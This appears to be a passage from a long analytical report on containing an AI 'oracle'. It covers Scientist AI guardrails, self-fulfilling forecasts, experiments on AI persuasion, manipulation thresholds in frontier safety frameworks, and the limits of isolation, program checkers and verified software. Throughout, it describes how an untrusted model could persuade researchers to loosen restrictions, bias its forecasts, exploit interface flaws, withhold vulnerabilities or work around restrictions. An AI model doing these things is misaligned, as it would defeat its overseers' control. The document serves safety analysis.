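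The predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) expresses this as the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where z runs over the explanations. Suppose the predictor assigns a 20% probability to a bug in the laboratory's test software, and a 90% probability to honesty scores falling if there is a bug and 10% if there isn't. It should then give a fall in the scores a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. An answer of 5% would be inconsistent with its other estimates, and training penalises inconsistency. This makes deception harder, because a false answer has to fit with the predictor's other answers on the subject.

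Bengio and colleagues call the predictor disinterested because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They hope to achieve this through consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the consequences of using its answers. This also rules out less obvious kinds of selection, such as releasing two versions for a month and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that version might be the one that was better at making its own forecasts come true. Developers may add the month's events to the data for a future predictor, but they may not use them to choose the present one. The predictor may still learn to forecast what its own answers will cause.

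Formally, the rule is a kind of symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given everything that came before, swapping them should make no difference to training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect on a predictor with a point that moves left or right along a line, in steps that the published predictions influence. A predictor with the symmetry can't steer the point to a target on the right from every starting position, because it would have to steer just as hard towards the mirror-image target on the left. It could still steer the point to the centre, which is its own mirror image, so the protection has gaps. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that it is difficult to test from outside whether a training process obeys the rule.

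A guardrail adds a further check. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the odds of that harm by more than the designers accept.

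The main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The predictors that training could start from can be sorted into bands by their distance from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training increases the share in any band. The share in each band is therefore at most C × R, so the average over all the bands, which is the chance of getting a dangerous predictor, can't be higher. In a made-up example where R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a million. The limit applies at every step of training.

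Almost everything therefore depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. To cause that harm, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

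They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is so small because the illustration treats the errors as independent. A predictor with one mistaken assumption about how people become dependent on a chatbot could make most of the 10,000 errors for that same reason. They concede in the appendix that dangerous predictors can be far more common if harmful errors lie in directions that training loss barely penalises. For C, they argue that training has no direct signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. That is plausible, but a trained network is so unlike a random one that it is hard to say how strongly training might favour them by accident. Nobody can compute C or R in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

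They say the result covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, data chosen to steer the predictor, agents that developers build on top of it, or interactions between several predictors. "Dangerous" means dangerous according to the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data fail to reveal doesn't count. The theorem also needs a separate assumption that the ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, because many releases that are acceptable individually could together cause harm.

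More computing power should bring the predictor closer to its target, and in the limit the system becomes as safe as the ideal posterior behind the same guardrail. If the assumptions hold, protection improves as the system becomes more accurate, whereas most safeguards weaken as systems improve. If the assumptions fail, developers might not notice, because a dangerous predictor can have the same training loss as the harmless ones in its band. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

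None of this applies to the model the laboratory already has, because the predictor must not start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. The paper gives requirements for preparing the data but no finished method. Even if Scientist AI is built, it would probably not be used alone, and *AI Safety* (2026) treats it as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

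### Predictions that change what they predict

Most research on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't alter the outcome, although even an honest forecast can. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. When the assumption fails, a scoring rule can reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome.

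In the company experiment, the company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If the oracle publishes a prediction p, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, so the forecast comes exactly true only when p is 10.5. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to predict 10.5, and would raise the company's profit by 75% without intending to.

The low-bandwidth oracle is vulnerable to this problem because people always read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking it only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, because the oracle then decides the outcome more than it predicts it. For example, if the laboratory asks which of its research projects will succeed and then assigns all its staff to the one the oracle names, almost any answer will look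 right.

The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. This suits warnings because, as Holtman points out, a forecast of what will go wrong is most useful if it makes people prevent it. For other purposes, Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the answer describes the wrong world. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the oracle's assumption is false.

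The alternative is to ask for an answer that remains true after people have heard it. Bengio and colleagues write this as the condition that the published probability must equal the predictor's estimate, given that the system publishes that probability. In the company example only one number meets the condition, but in other cases there may be several, or none. Heitzig describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would prove accurate because it scares the investors off, and 0.9 would prove accurate because it attracts their money. An answer of 0.8 also meets the condition, though only precariously. By choosing among these numbers, the oracle makes a decision about her company, and a system with hidden preferences could use that freedom.

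In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor doesn't make this choice. The surrounding software does, using written criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig wants to remove the choice altogether by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C. The oracle must report the smallest set C for which

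C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

If a reader narrows the answer to any part of it and acts on that part, the outcome will still lie within the set. Every outcome in the set could come about this way. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, so the oracle has no choice of answer. If the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set contains a single number.

If the oracle reports an interval and people's reactions meet certain conditions, the interval runs from the probability of success when the oracle gives no answer to the probability reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast for its own effect. In Heitzig's example, the founder's chance with no answer is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would lower it to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and so on down to 0.1, so the interval would be 0.1 to 0.4. In his full version of the example, uncertainty itself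 unsettles the founder and the conditions fail. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set then contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points above that. A variant that includes all three self-fulfilling answers gives 0.1 to 0.9, which treats them evenly but would be little use to her. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

Other researchers have tried to change the incentives while keeping single-number forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses conditional forecasts to do this, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

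Heitzig's rule removes the oracle's freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers, but somebody still has to estimate f, the reaction to each answer the oracle might give. We can only observe the reaction to the answer it does give, so most of these estimates can never be checked. Heitzig would have a neural network trained only for accuracy make them. If the laboratory's untrusted model made them instead, it could control the oracle's answer by biasing its estimates of how people would react, even if the rule were applied correctly.

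## Whether superhuman persuasion defeats an oracle's restrictions

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their oracles to have either too little output to manipulate a reader or no incentive to do so. The laboratory's model has neither limit. It writes free text, its goals are uncertain, and researchers act on its answers every day. The best-known objection to oracles, that a persuasive enough one could persuade its reader to remove the restrictions, therefore fully applies to it.

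### What the argument assumes

The argument has five premises:

1. Somebody must read the oracle's answers and act on them.
2. At least one of the answers that the restriction permits would lead that reader to loosen it.
3. The system can find such an answer.
4. The system wants the restriction loosened.
5. The reader's precautions don't stop it.

If all five are true, the restriction fails even though the barrier has no flaw.

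An oracle is useful only if somebody acts on its answers, although machines could judge some of those answers in place of people. Nobody can rule out that the laboratory's model has the goal of loosening its restrictions, and it could have that goal without aiming to escape. A model whose only goal is to finish its task might aim to get an internet connection that would let it finish sooner.

Whether a permitted answer could persuade its reader to loosen a restriction depends on the reader as well as the system. A careful researcher might agree to a small change, such as running one script unread or showing the model last month's logs, because there are often good reasons to do these things. It is hard to imagine a message that would make the same researcher connect the isolated machine to the internet. A reader whom no text could persuade would also ignore a correct argument that the restriction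 was too tight. The laboratory would do better to give the decision to somebody who never talks to the model, so that the model would have to persuade the reader to persuade that person.

Greater capability most directly helps the system find the right answer and get past the reader's precautions. The system doesn't need to succeed every time. Suppose one conversation in a thousand ends with a researcher granting something she shouldn't, and 20 researchers each talk to the model once a day for 250 working days. The chance of at least one success in those 5,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%. If a second person, just as hard to persuade, has to approve every change, the chance per conversation falls to one in a million and the chance over the year to about 0.5%. This assumes the two people's mistakes are independent. If both read the same persuasive argument, the chance will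 be higher.

In informal "AI-box" games, one person plays a confined AI and another plays its keeper, and some keepers have agreed to let the AI out. The games are weak evidence because there have been few of them, the players volunteered, many of the conversations remain secret, and the person playing the AI has only human powers of persuasion. Giving in also doesn't release a real AI. Researchers have since measured how well AI models persuade people, but not yet how well they persuade people to remove a safeguard.

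### Whether larger models persuade better

If persuasion improved steadily with general capability, a laboratory could predict roughly when its readers would be in danger, but an early experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that it does not. They tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people and found sharply diminishing returns to model size. However, each participant saw only one message, as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and the most advanced models tested dated from 2024.

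A conversation gives a model more opportunities to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. The participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the percentage-point difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

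They estimated that a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model adds about 1.6 points, and a hundredfold increase about 3.2. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained with more than five times as much computation.

To make models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues then built a second model to predict how each reply would change a person's mind, and had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. One small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference, and giving them information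 about the person added less than half a point on average.

A prompt that told models to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one that only told them to be as persuasive as possible. This prompt also worked better than prompts based on storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

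A model's score on research tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it persuades. Further training could make it more persuasive without making it a better researcher, and the laboratory might cause this by accident. If the laboratory rewards its oracle for answers that researchers accept, it is selecting replies partly for their effect on a reader, much as the second model did in the experiment.

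Chen and colleagues draw a different conclusion about general capability. They compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with political campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models moved 13.6% of people to oppose an increase, while an advertisement moved an estimated 5.9%. The researchers based that estimate on an earlier study because a technical fault had left their own video blank.

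An earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference between an older Claude model and human-made advertisements. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. This may be right, but the newer models also had different later training, which Hackenburg's group found could matter more than size. The comparison with advertisements is also uneven, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas a typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the model.

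The two groups also disagree about whether facts and evidence make a model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-based prompt and found no advantage overall. The prompt slightly helped some models, but GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. A laboratory therefore can't assume that what makes one model persuasive will work for the next model.

### AI against champion debaters

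*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving people and AI models the same task in the same chat window. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, and a program then paired each participant at random with a human persuader or a model. The researchers didn't tell them which. Participants rated the position again after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

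The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

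| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other leads come from an analysis that pools three experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none did better than the AI average. The best was a coached debater, whose estimated effect of 9.9 points was 4 points below that average.

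Coaching helped the debaters little, if at all. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, looked at which of their past conversations had worked, and saw what the AI would have said in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

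Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

The most likely explanation is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. Comparing averages can't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. The researchers suggest, for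 example, that people might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

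When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were also no longer detectably more generous towards the charity than the others.

### What shorter and slower answers would achieve

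These results give the laboratory a reason to limit how much its oracle writes. The laboratory can enforce limits with software outside the model that cuts off long answers and delays the next one. These limits don't depend on the model's cooperation, and they stay the same as the model improves.

Such limits would make the oracle less persuasive but not harmless. The restricted AI matched champion debaters, who shifted opinions by almost 10 points, so an oracle under these limits would still be about as persuasive as they were. Allowing only one answer per conversation would help somewhat. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive than one from GPT-4.5. We calculate from the differences in points that a single message from either model still shifted opinions by about 7 points.

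The limits in the experiment were also much looser than those of a low-bandwidth oracle. At eight bits per character, 55 words are about 2,700 bits, and the restricted AI sent six such messages in a typical conversation. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example allowed five bits. The experiment therefore shows that limiting an AI to a few hundred words doesn't prevent persuasion, but it didn't test whether limiting it to a choice from a short list would.

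The study also doesn't show whether length or speed mattered, because the researchers restricted both together. The difference is important for research, where an oracle might deliver a long report overnight. The report could contain hundreds of claims, but its reader would have time to check them. That delay should help if people are persuaded because they can't stop to think, but it may achieve little if they are persuaded by the number of claims. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which suggests that the reader would need to spend the extra time checking the claims, not just rereading them.

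A word limit would also take away detail that the laboratory wants. A density of 37 claims in 14 minutes may be more than anyone can weigh in a conversation about the minimum wage, but it may be what a researcher needs in an analysis of a failed training run. A limit of 55 words would rule out most code and most explanations of it. The laboratory could allow long technical answers and apply the limit only when the model discusses its own access or restrictions, but somebody would have to decide which answers fall under that rule. For example, a technical analysis that ends by recommending more data also touches on the model's access.

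Finally, the tie with the debaters was found with particular models from 2025 and 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues had told these models to persuade by giving information, and a word limit badly hampers that strategy. A more capable system might choose its 55 words better. The limit would still hold, but it could give less protection as AI becomes able to do more within it.

### From changed opinions to a lifted safeguard

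None of these experiments tested whether a trained researcher could be persuaded to lift a safeguard. That is probably harder than changing someone's opinion about public policy, but the experiments may also understate the danger.

The participants lost nothing by agreeing with a stranger about housing or taxes, and at most £1 by giving to a well-known charity. A researcher who lifts a safeguard breaks a rule she has agreed to, can lose her job, and may believe that lives depend on her decision. She also knows that she is talking to an AI, and that her employer thinks it could be hostile. This last difference may matter less than it seems, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But labelling a message as AI-generated is a much weaker warning than telling the researcher that the system may be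 trying to manipulate her.

Expertise probably gives some protection, but not much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These participants were members of the public who differed in how much they knew about British politics, and nobody has run the experiment on specialists talking about their own field.

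The average shift can also understate how much persuasion affects decisions. Suppose a researcher's willingness to grant a request runs from 0 to 100, and she grants it at 50. A 13-point shift changes her decision if she starts at 40, but not if she starts at 5. The laboratory can train its staff to start at 5 when the model asks for internet access, but the model can choose what to ask for, and it would do best to pick requests its reader is already close to granting. In the experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Some of those people would have switched anyway, because people's ratings vary from day to day, but the difference between AI and human persuaders is large.

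Opinions drift back after persuasion, so requiring a month's wait before loosening any restriction would let some of the effect fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. But a reader who uses the oracle every day would hear from it throughout that month. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, and the laboratory's researchers would have hundreds. The waiting period would work better if the reader stopped using the model until the decision, or if someone else made the decision. Some changes are also hard to reverse. If a researcher gives the model internet access for an afternoon, revoking it that evening may not undo what the model did with it.

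Another difference is that all the persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead might not extend to contests with people whom the audience already trusts, which would help a researcher whose colleagues argue against loosening the restriction. But an oracle, even a hostile one, can also earn trust by doing its job. If it has been right about several hundred bugs, its reader has good evidence that its technical advice is worth following, and she may extend this trust to its advice about its own restrictions, where its interests could differ from hers.

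The subject matter also differs. Someone who hears a false claim about immigration has other sources and may have held views on the subject for years, but a researcher asks an oracle about things she can't easily find out for herself. If it answers that her experiment can't succeed without access to another database, she may have to redo much of the work to check. This would count as persuasion by the argument's definition, but it would be hard to tell from an honest technical request, because sometimes the database really would be necessary.

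The experiments provide little evidence about precautions. The coaching taught debaters to persuade others, not to resist being persuaded, so their disappointing results don't show that training is useless against AI persuasion. The experiments also didn't test the kinds of precaution a laboratory would use, such as a written rule that no argument from the oracle can count as a reason to loosen its restrictions, or an approver who sees only the request and never the conversation. These might work well even against a very persuasive system, because they don't depend on anyone winning an argument with it. Their weakness is that staff have to keep following them even though the oracle's requests are nearly always sensible.

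The claim that a capable enough system could persuade any reader to release it goes far beyond the evidence. The experiments show steady effects on average opinions and small donations, but no sign of a message that works on everybody. A weaker claim is much more plausible. A persuasive oracle that talks to many readers over a long time would probably get some of them to loosen a restriction, unless the laboratory gives them no power to do so. If so, the oracle's protection against persuasion would weaken through a series of concessions, most of which would look reasonable to the people who made them.

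### What the manipulation thresholds measure

Google DeepMind is one of the few companies with a formal threshold for this kind of ability. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no further measures. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough that this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls this level exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

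To test for it, the company runs an experiment much like those on political persuasion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one with 610 participants. Some talked to a model that was instructed to change their minds and could use manipulative techniques, while the others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

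Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level, or even come near the lower "alert threshold" that would prompt a closer look. In separate tests, the new model used manipulative techniques more often than the old one, but the company saw no evidence that this made it more effective. But an experiment with 610 people could miss a modest improvement. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the restricted AI with the coached debaters, they used more than 1,000 conversations per group, and their estimate was still uncertain by more than 1.5 points in either direction.

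Later models have also stayed below the threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) states in an August model card that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached none of the framework's critical levels or the lower levels the company now tracks.

This is consistent with AI's victory over champion debaters, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models in that study. A model can be more persuasive than any person in a 14-minute chat without being able to cause severe harm to society, which is what the threshold is about. The company also compares its models with flashcards, not with skilled people, so its test isn't designed to show when a model becomes better than human persuaders.

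The threshold is even less informative about the risk to a laboratory's own readers, because Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which somebody uses a model to manipulate other people. For misuse risks, the company requires evidence that its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it. Its researchers could therefore work every day with a model that has reached the critical level for manipulation without this evidence being required.

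The framework does have a separate level for misalignment that covers risky internal uses. It concerns whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. The tests for Gemini 3 Pro measured whether it could pursue a goal without raising suspicion, or work out facts about its own circumstances. These tests might miss an oracle that openly gives its reader convincing reasons to loosen a restriction, because it would not need to hide anything.

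Other documents also separate manipulation from loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) groups harmful manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks and assesses loss of control separately, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). This makes sense for a company that worries about scammers and propagandists. But the most important person an oracle could manipulate is its reader, and testing that would require an experiment in which researchers talk to a model and then decide whether to give it more access.

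## Whether the barrier around the system holds

A laboratory could take every precaution against persuasion and still lose control of its oracle if the model could affect the world other than through its answers. The absent-option argument and the designs for low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles all depend on the assumption that it cannot.

Barriers rest on several different things, and rising capability doesn't affect them all equally.

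| The barrier rests on | Example in the laboratory | It holds as long as |
|---|---|---|
| A missing connection | The machine has no network hardware | Nobody has overlooked another connection |
| Formally verified software | An interface with a mathematical proof that it passes only text | The proof covers the right property and the hardware works as assumed |
| Ordinary software | The same interface, tested but not proved | The model cannot find and exploit a flaw |
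| A problem assumed to be hard | A signature check on new software | Nobody can solve the problem in time |
| A rule that screens actions | A checker that decides which of the model's programs may run | The rule recognises dangerous programs |

### Missing connections

A model can't send data through a cable that isn't there, however capable it becomes. Physical separation can still fail if the staff are wrong about what the machine is connected to. Somebody may have left a wireless chip in it, or may plug in a laptop to repair it. Electronic equipment also affects its surroundings in ways its designers never meant as communication, and a very capable system might understand these effects better than the people who installed it. Something outside would still have to pick up the effect and respond to it, so the danger is smaller in a bare room than in an office full of devices.

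*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes the extreme case of a system sealed in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and notes that complete isolation would also mean giving up the system's benefits. The laboratory has to keep one connection so that a researcher can read the answers. It can remove all the others, but it then needs software or a person to make sure that only answers pass through.

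### Why no rule can sort every program

If the laboratory also wanted to run some of the programs its model writes, it would need a rule that lets harmless programs run and stops harmful ones. Computer scientists have shown that no such rule can be right about every program, even with unlimited computing power.

The proofs build on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues use this to show that a perfect harm checker can't exist. Suppose one did. Take any program T and write a longer one that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The longer program is harmful exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether T stops, which Turing proved no program can do for every T.

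Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the perfect checker, so they conclude that containment is impossible in principle.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks whether two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, could together classify every program. Every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. If the rule is "never open the safe", running a program until it opens the safe proves a violation. But no rulebook can certify every program that obeys the rule, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may open the safe on the next. If the rule is that a program must eventually answer every request, or that its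 output must not depend on a secret, each rulebook will miss some of the programs it should cover.

One of his examples is a short program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Another program opens the safe only if the rulebook certifies that it never will. A rulebook that is never wrong can't certify this program, so the program does nothing, and the rulebook has failed to certify a safe program. Adding a rule for this program doesn't solve the problem, because the longer rulebook will have its own counterexample.

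Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend the argument to AI agents, which they treat as language models that repeatedly run programs on a computer and read the results. They prove that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without blocking any others. A list of approved tools doesn't help if one of the tools can run other programs, because a dangerous program can then be passed to that tool as data. The laboratory's list of 50 approved scripts avoids this weakness only if the model can name a script but can't supply its input.

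### What limits on time and memory change

Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes the question answerable in principle. If a program may run for only an hour, a gatekeeper can run it in isolation for an hour and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than this on every program.

Checking a whole agent can take far longer. If an agent remembers its last 100 entries, each a digit from 0 to 9, a checker that can only observe what the agent does may have to examine more than 10^100 situations, by Franco and Gershenson's formula. Even if the checker can also read the agent's full description, there is no known method that is fast in every case.

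Ordinary programs are much easier to judge than these worst cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He also tried eight checkers on programs written to defeat them, and only the checker that ran each program for its full time was right.

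The laboratory therefore has to consider which kind of program its model would write. A weak model that makes occasional mistakes probably writes programs more like the random ones. A capable and hostile model could design its programs to get past the checker. A screening rule can protect less against such a model even though nobody has changed the rule and its record on ordinary programs is excellent.

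### Removing a channel without judging what would use it

The theorems in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* concern a gatekeeper who must tell safe programs from unsafe ones. This is narrower than the title, which suggests that no barrier could work. A laboratory that removes a connection doesn't have to make that distinction, because it stops both kinds of program. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this approach because it also stops harmless actions.

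Their proof even relies on isolation. They assume that running T cannot hurt anyone, because T runs on an idealised computer cut off from the outside world. If isolated computation could do harm, the longer program might be harmful even when T never stopped, and the proof would fail.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper doesn't need perfect classification, only a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It may reject anything not on the list. Such a list is easy to check if the laboratory has to admit only a few permitted answers. But the gatekeeper also rejects harmless programs, and this can get worse as programs become more complex. In an exhaustive test on tiny model systems, the simplest list admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

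Even after a connection is removed, people can still act on the system's answers. If an answer is a program, a researcher has to decide whether to run it, and the theorems apply to her decision. Franco and Gershenson similarly compare a person who follows a chatbot's plain-language advice to a computer that runs a program it has received as data, and argue that nobody can verify in general that such advice is safe. The comparison is loose, because a person can ignore advice. But it correctly implies that an oracle restriction avoids the theorems only if people are willing to reject answers they can't judge, including many that would have been harmless.

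### Software with and without a proof

The interface that passes answers to the researcher can have flaws. Developers can rule out many of them through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Alfonseca and colleagues think formal verification can't contain a superintelligence, because it works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. That is a good reason not to expect a proof about the model, but the laboratory needs one only about the interface, which can be a very simple program.

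Engineers already use related methods. Pérez-Acle cites eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. In another method, proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof of safety that the receiving computer checks. Both methods reject some safe programs, as his theorems imply they must.

A correct proof stays correct no matter how capable the model becomes, but it covers only the property the developers wrote down, on hardware that behaves as they assumed. A proof that an interface passes only text doesn't cover a faulty memory chip, or text that causes damage when another program opens it. A more capable model would be more likely to find such a gap, so a verified barrier can still weaken as models improve, though less than an unverified one would.

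Most software has no such proof. Developers test it and fix flaws as people find them. Whether it holds depends on how well the model can find a flaw and use it to make the software do something it shouldn't.

AI models' exploitation skills have recently improved very quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, on which Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. By June, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better.

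The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than in the 2025 baseline, but companies were also spending much more to find them. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

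The curl result is encouraging because it suggests that developers can check software so thoroughly that a strong model finds little more in it. But curl may still have flaws that only a better model could find. The laboratory can have AI models search its interface for flaws before putting an untrusted model behind it. It shouldn't rely on the untrusted model for this search, because that model could report some flaws and withhold others.

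A model can try to get past a barrier without having hostile goals. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Problems that everybody assumes are hard

Digital signatures and most encryption depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For RSA, the problem is recovering two large prime numbers from their product. If the laboratory's machine accepts new software only with an RSA signature, this part of the barrier holds as long as nobody, including the model, can factor the number in the laboratory's key.

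Factoring has mostly advanced step by step. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest public RSA challenge number that had been factored was 829 bits long. The record then rose to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896, as Ivezic reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the later record with Claude and published the two factors in *RSA-896* (2026).

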